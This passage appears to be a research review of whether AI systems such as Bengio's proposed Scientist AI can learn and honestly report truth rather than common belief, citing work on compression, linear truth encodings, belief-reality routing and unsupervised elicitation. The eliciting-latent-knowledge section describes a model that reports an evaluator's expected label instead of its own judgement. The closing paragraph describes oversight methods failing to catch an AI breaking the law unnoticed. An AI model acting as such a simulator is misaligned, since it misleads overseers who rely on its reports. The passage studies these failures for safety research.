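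Entailments let measurements test claims that nobody has measured directly. If the Earth were a disc accelerating steadily upward, gravity should be equally strong everywhere on it, but instruments find about 9.78 m/s² at the equator and 9.83 near the poles. Entailments can also expose mistaken beliefs about mathematics. Many people think a group of 23 is far too small for an even chance that two members share a birthday, but computing the probability from arithmetic they accept gives 50.7 percent. Truth differs from common belief in that everything entailed by true premises is also true, whether or not people believe it.

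The reply is therefore strongest for mathematics, for anything instruments can measure, and for claims with many consequences that someone has checked. It is weak for an isolated detail such as the king's birth date, because every paraphrase and translation repeats the chronicle's error and nothing measurable follows from the date. Intentions and private thoughts are also difficult, and Bengio and colleagues class them as unobservable. The researchers do not guarantee that the system would converge on moral truth, if there is such a thing.

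They propose several tests for a working system (Remark 4.12). Some of these would not distinguish truth from belief:

| Test | Would a variable that tracks belief pass? |
|---|---|
| A claim gets the same answer as its paraphrases and translations | Usually, because people who believe a claim believe its translation |
| A claim and its negation get opposite answers | Usually, because few people accept both |
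| A conclusion is at least as probable as the premises that entail it | Not where people accept the premises but miss the conclusion |
| "x is true" and "people say x" get different answers where they should | No, but the tester must know of common beliefs that are false |

Developers could apply the last row to a historical case. Around 1980, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Researchers later showed that a bacterium causes many of them. A Predictor trained only on records from before that discovery should assign a lower probability to the claim that stress causes ulcers than to the claim that doctors say it does, though nobody could expect it to name the bacterium.

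### Does training favour the simpler story?

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) provides some evidence on compression from ordinary language models. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured the probability a model gave the correct solution as a share of the total it gave that solution and every wrong one his error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50 percent.

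When the errors were random, the largest of these models, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solutions 59.0 percent of the probability. When the errors all followed one false rule, it gave them 49.3 percent on problems where both solutions had the same length. Smaller models did not favour the correct solutions in either case. The usual test, which compares the correct solution with a single wrong one, would have exaggerated the preference. Random errors divide their probability among many forms, so a model that only copies frequencies will rate the correct solution above any single wrong one.

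Krestnikov also tested whether compression explains the preference. He wrote false rules that stored 1, 4, 16 or 64 arbitrary numbers, each taking more information to describe than the last. If models favour the more compressible answer, the correct solution should do best against the longest rule. Its share was 55.6, 51.9, 52.6 and 51.3 percent, from the shortest rule to the longest. He concludes that compression motivated the study but says the results do not show that it explains the preference. The 55.6 percent is puzzling because a rule with one stored number is also a consistent falsehood, yet the models still slightly favoured the correct solution over it.

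In larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters, the correct solution's share fell from about 5 points above 50 percent to about 7 points below when the model could learn which wrong answer would appear. A mistaken belief that people hold consistently is closer to a learnable pattern than to random error. These models lacked the marks that Scientist AI would have on solutions confirmed by computation, so the results do not test the whole design. They suggest, however, that compression alone would not remove a consistent falsehood.

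### Getting an honest answer

A system could learn the truth and still not report it. The problem of training an AI to report what it believes is called eliciting latent knowledge, and Paul Christiano and colleagues described it in 2021. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) model the problem with diagrams that show cause and effect in the system's environment, what the system can observe and what earns it a reward. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the system considers most probable.

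In one of their examples, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and developers train a model to match the labels. If all 10,000 training labels are right, a model that reports its own best judgement and a model that predicts the engineer's label will both get a perfect score. Suppose the developers then give both models code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. The first model labels the code incorrect, while the second, an "evaluation simulator", labels it correct.

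Their main theorem generalises the example. Suppose training rewards answers that match an evaluator's best guess, and the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances. If the training strategy does not favour any of the systems that perform optimally in training over the others, it may produce the evaluation simulator. Therefore, a strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour cannot guarantee an honest system.

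The theorem shows that the bad outcome is possible, not that it is likely. Its assumption of indifference would not hold for a training method that favoured honest systems for some other reason, perhaps because they were simpler. The other assumptions mostly make the developers' task easier: the system and the developers describe the world with the same variables, every question clearly refers to one of them, and the system never misperceives what it observes.

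Mistakes during training are worse if the system can learn their pattern. Suppose the engineer always overlooks one kind of bug, which occurs in 5 percent of the training code. An honest model that spots the bug scores 95 percent, while the simulator scores 100. Friedl and colleagues prove that in this situation, under some further conditions, every optimal system is a simulator. One of these conditions is that the system's answers affect nothing but its reward.

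The theorem resembles the earlier result that reports cannot identify a shared error, because in both cases two hypotheses fit all the available data and differ elsewhere. But the earlier result limits what a learner can find out, while the theorem limits what developers can be sure the learner will tell them. The code model, for example, may have identified the bug correctly. Checking a random sample of claims addresses the earlier problem by measuring the shared error rate. In the theorem's case, even perfectly checked training answers do not guarantee honesty, because the simulator also gets them right. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work could base the feedback on a system's internal workings.

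They also state that their results apply to Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that only the exact Bayesian posterior minimises, so formally Scientist AI is not indifferent in the required sense. In practice, however, developers can compare a Predictor only with the records they have and with its own other answers. Whether these comparisons would rule out a Predictor that reports people's beliefs instead of facts depends on the assumptions about meaning.

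The step that sorts records into facts and communication acts is also a kind of evaluator. If it regularly labeled one type of textbook error as fact, the Predictor could learn that a "fact" is whatever the sorting step accepts. Bengio and colleagues expect sorting errors to be rare and recommend checking the data. They also want the system to reason through explicit statements that people can inspect, and to score lower when its stated reasons do not support its conclusion. They acknowledge that this does not fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because the network might contain information it never states.

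### Truth variables inside language models

Researchers can often separate true statements from false ones by applying a simple classifier to a language model's internal activations. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation of how this could become possible in a model trained only to predict text. If true statements tend to appear near other true ones, and false statements near other false ones, detecting one falsehood helps the model predict what comes next.

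They demonstrate this with artificial sequences of two subjects and two attributes, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. When there are very many possible attributes, a model that can tell which kind of sequence it is reading saves an average of

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits in predicting the second attribute. That is a full bit when half the sequences are true and about 0.08 bits when 99 percent are.

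With ρ at 0.99, tracking truth improved predictions less, but a one-layer model still learned to do it. The model memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 training steps. After around 7,500 steps, a linear boundary between true and false sequences appeared abruptly in its activations, and the model became less confident in the memorised attribute after a falsehood. Llama 3 8B, a full-sized model, behaved similarly. It gave the correct ending of a sentence about 4.5 times as much probability after true sentences as after two false ones. Shifting its activations towards the average for true statements tended to make the correct ending more probable again.

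The evidence that real falsehoods cluster is weaker. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, 2.1 percent of the events that annotators had labelled with certainty were "false", and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. However, such labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so a true sentence such as "The attack did not take place" may describe a "false" event.

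In these experiments, "true" means the attribute that appears most often with a subject. If the training text consistently gave a wrong attribute for every subject, the artificial data would be the same except for the names, and the model would develop the same boundary, with the falsehoods on the "true" side. The signal thus tracks shared belief. It can still help with repeated falsehoods that appear beside other claims most documents contradict. The claim that the Earth is flat usually appears in such text, so a model can learn to expect more falsehoods there. The king's wrong birth date lacks this cue because it appears in encyclopaedias that are otherwise accurate.

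Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied a different ability, keeping a character's belief separate from the facts. Given "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red," a model should complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". Several 7-billion-parameter models could work out what a character would believe from what she had seen, but 3-billion-parameter models could not do so reliably.

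To find out how the models do this, Steele and colleagues copied small components of the internal activations from one prompt to another. One component stores the colour, whether the question is about belief or reality. When fitted to control answers about Anna's belief, it had 87 to 95 percent as much effect on answers about reality in three families of models. Two other components, a belief selector and a reality selector, are active at the end of the question and determine which colour the model gives. Copying the belief selector always made a model answer with the colour Anna believes is the real one, and copying the reality selector always made it answer with the actual colour. Removing the belief selector from one model reduced its accuracy on questions about belief from 96 percent to zero, and removing the reality selector reduced its accuracy on questions about reality from 100 percent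 to 2 percent.

This is encouraging for Scientist AI, because it shows that a network trained on text can represent a claim separately from whether someone believes it and whether it is true. But the prompts in the experiment label what is real, and a falsehood repeated throughout the training text usually has no such label. When the question was simply "The cup is", the models mostly gave the colour described as real, so they may also treat unattributed statements in their training text as descriptions of reality. The records in Scientist AI would add labels like "Anna believes" to ordinary claims, but for most of those claims nobody can add a sentence beginning "In reality" that states what is true.

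### When another feature stands out more than truth

Some methods try to get truthful answers from a language model without labelled examples. One searches the model's activations for a direction along which a claim and its negation get confident, opposite scores. Truth meets this condition, but so does any other property that exactly one of the two claims has, such as being what most people believe. Another method, from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. For small training sets, a model fine-tuned on these labels can do as well as one fine-tuned on the correct labels.

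The second method depends on the model already having a prominent concept that matches the question. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes a deliberately impossible test in which the poem that mentions the sun always counts as the better of two. The model is told only to pick the better poem, and the method does no better than random guessing.

The opposite danger is that the model has a concept more prominent than truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) by giving models school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. Adding a character who agreed with one solution, chosen at random, lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points,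 and a change of tense by less than 2.

The methods failed more seriously on political statements from a fact-checking website. Each statement had one label for factual correctness and an unrelated one for political leaning. When the prompt asked about correctness, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the political labels better than the correctness labels. The only exceptions combined several classifiers, and these did not work reliably across the other tests. Training on easy labelled questions, such as which of two numbers is larger, did not solve the problem either.

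These tests were also easier than a real application because Canavan and colleagues used the correct answers to decide which end of the scale meant "true" for the classifiers trained without labels. The label swap therefore could not lower those classifiers' scores.

The methods were also poor at recognising questions without a factual answer. On a mixture of mathematical solutions and political value judgements, they assigned about as much confidence to the value judgements as to the mathematics. This matters for Scientist AI because Bengio and colleagues want it to express uncertainty or decline to answer when a statement's meaning is poorly anchored.

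Canavan and colleagues could detect all these failures because they had the correct answers. Someone using the same methods to catch an AI system breaking the law in ways people would not notice would have no correct answers to check against. A method that had found the wrong feature could then keep giving confident, consistent verdicts until its errors caused serious harm.
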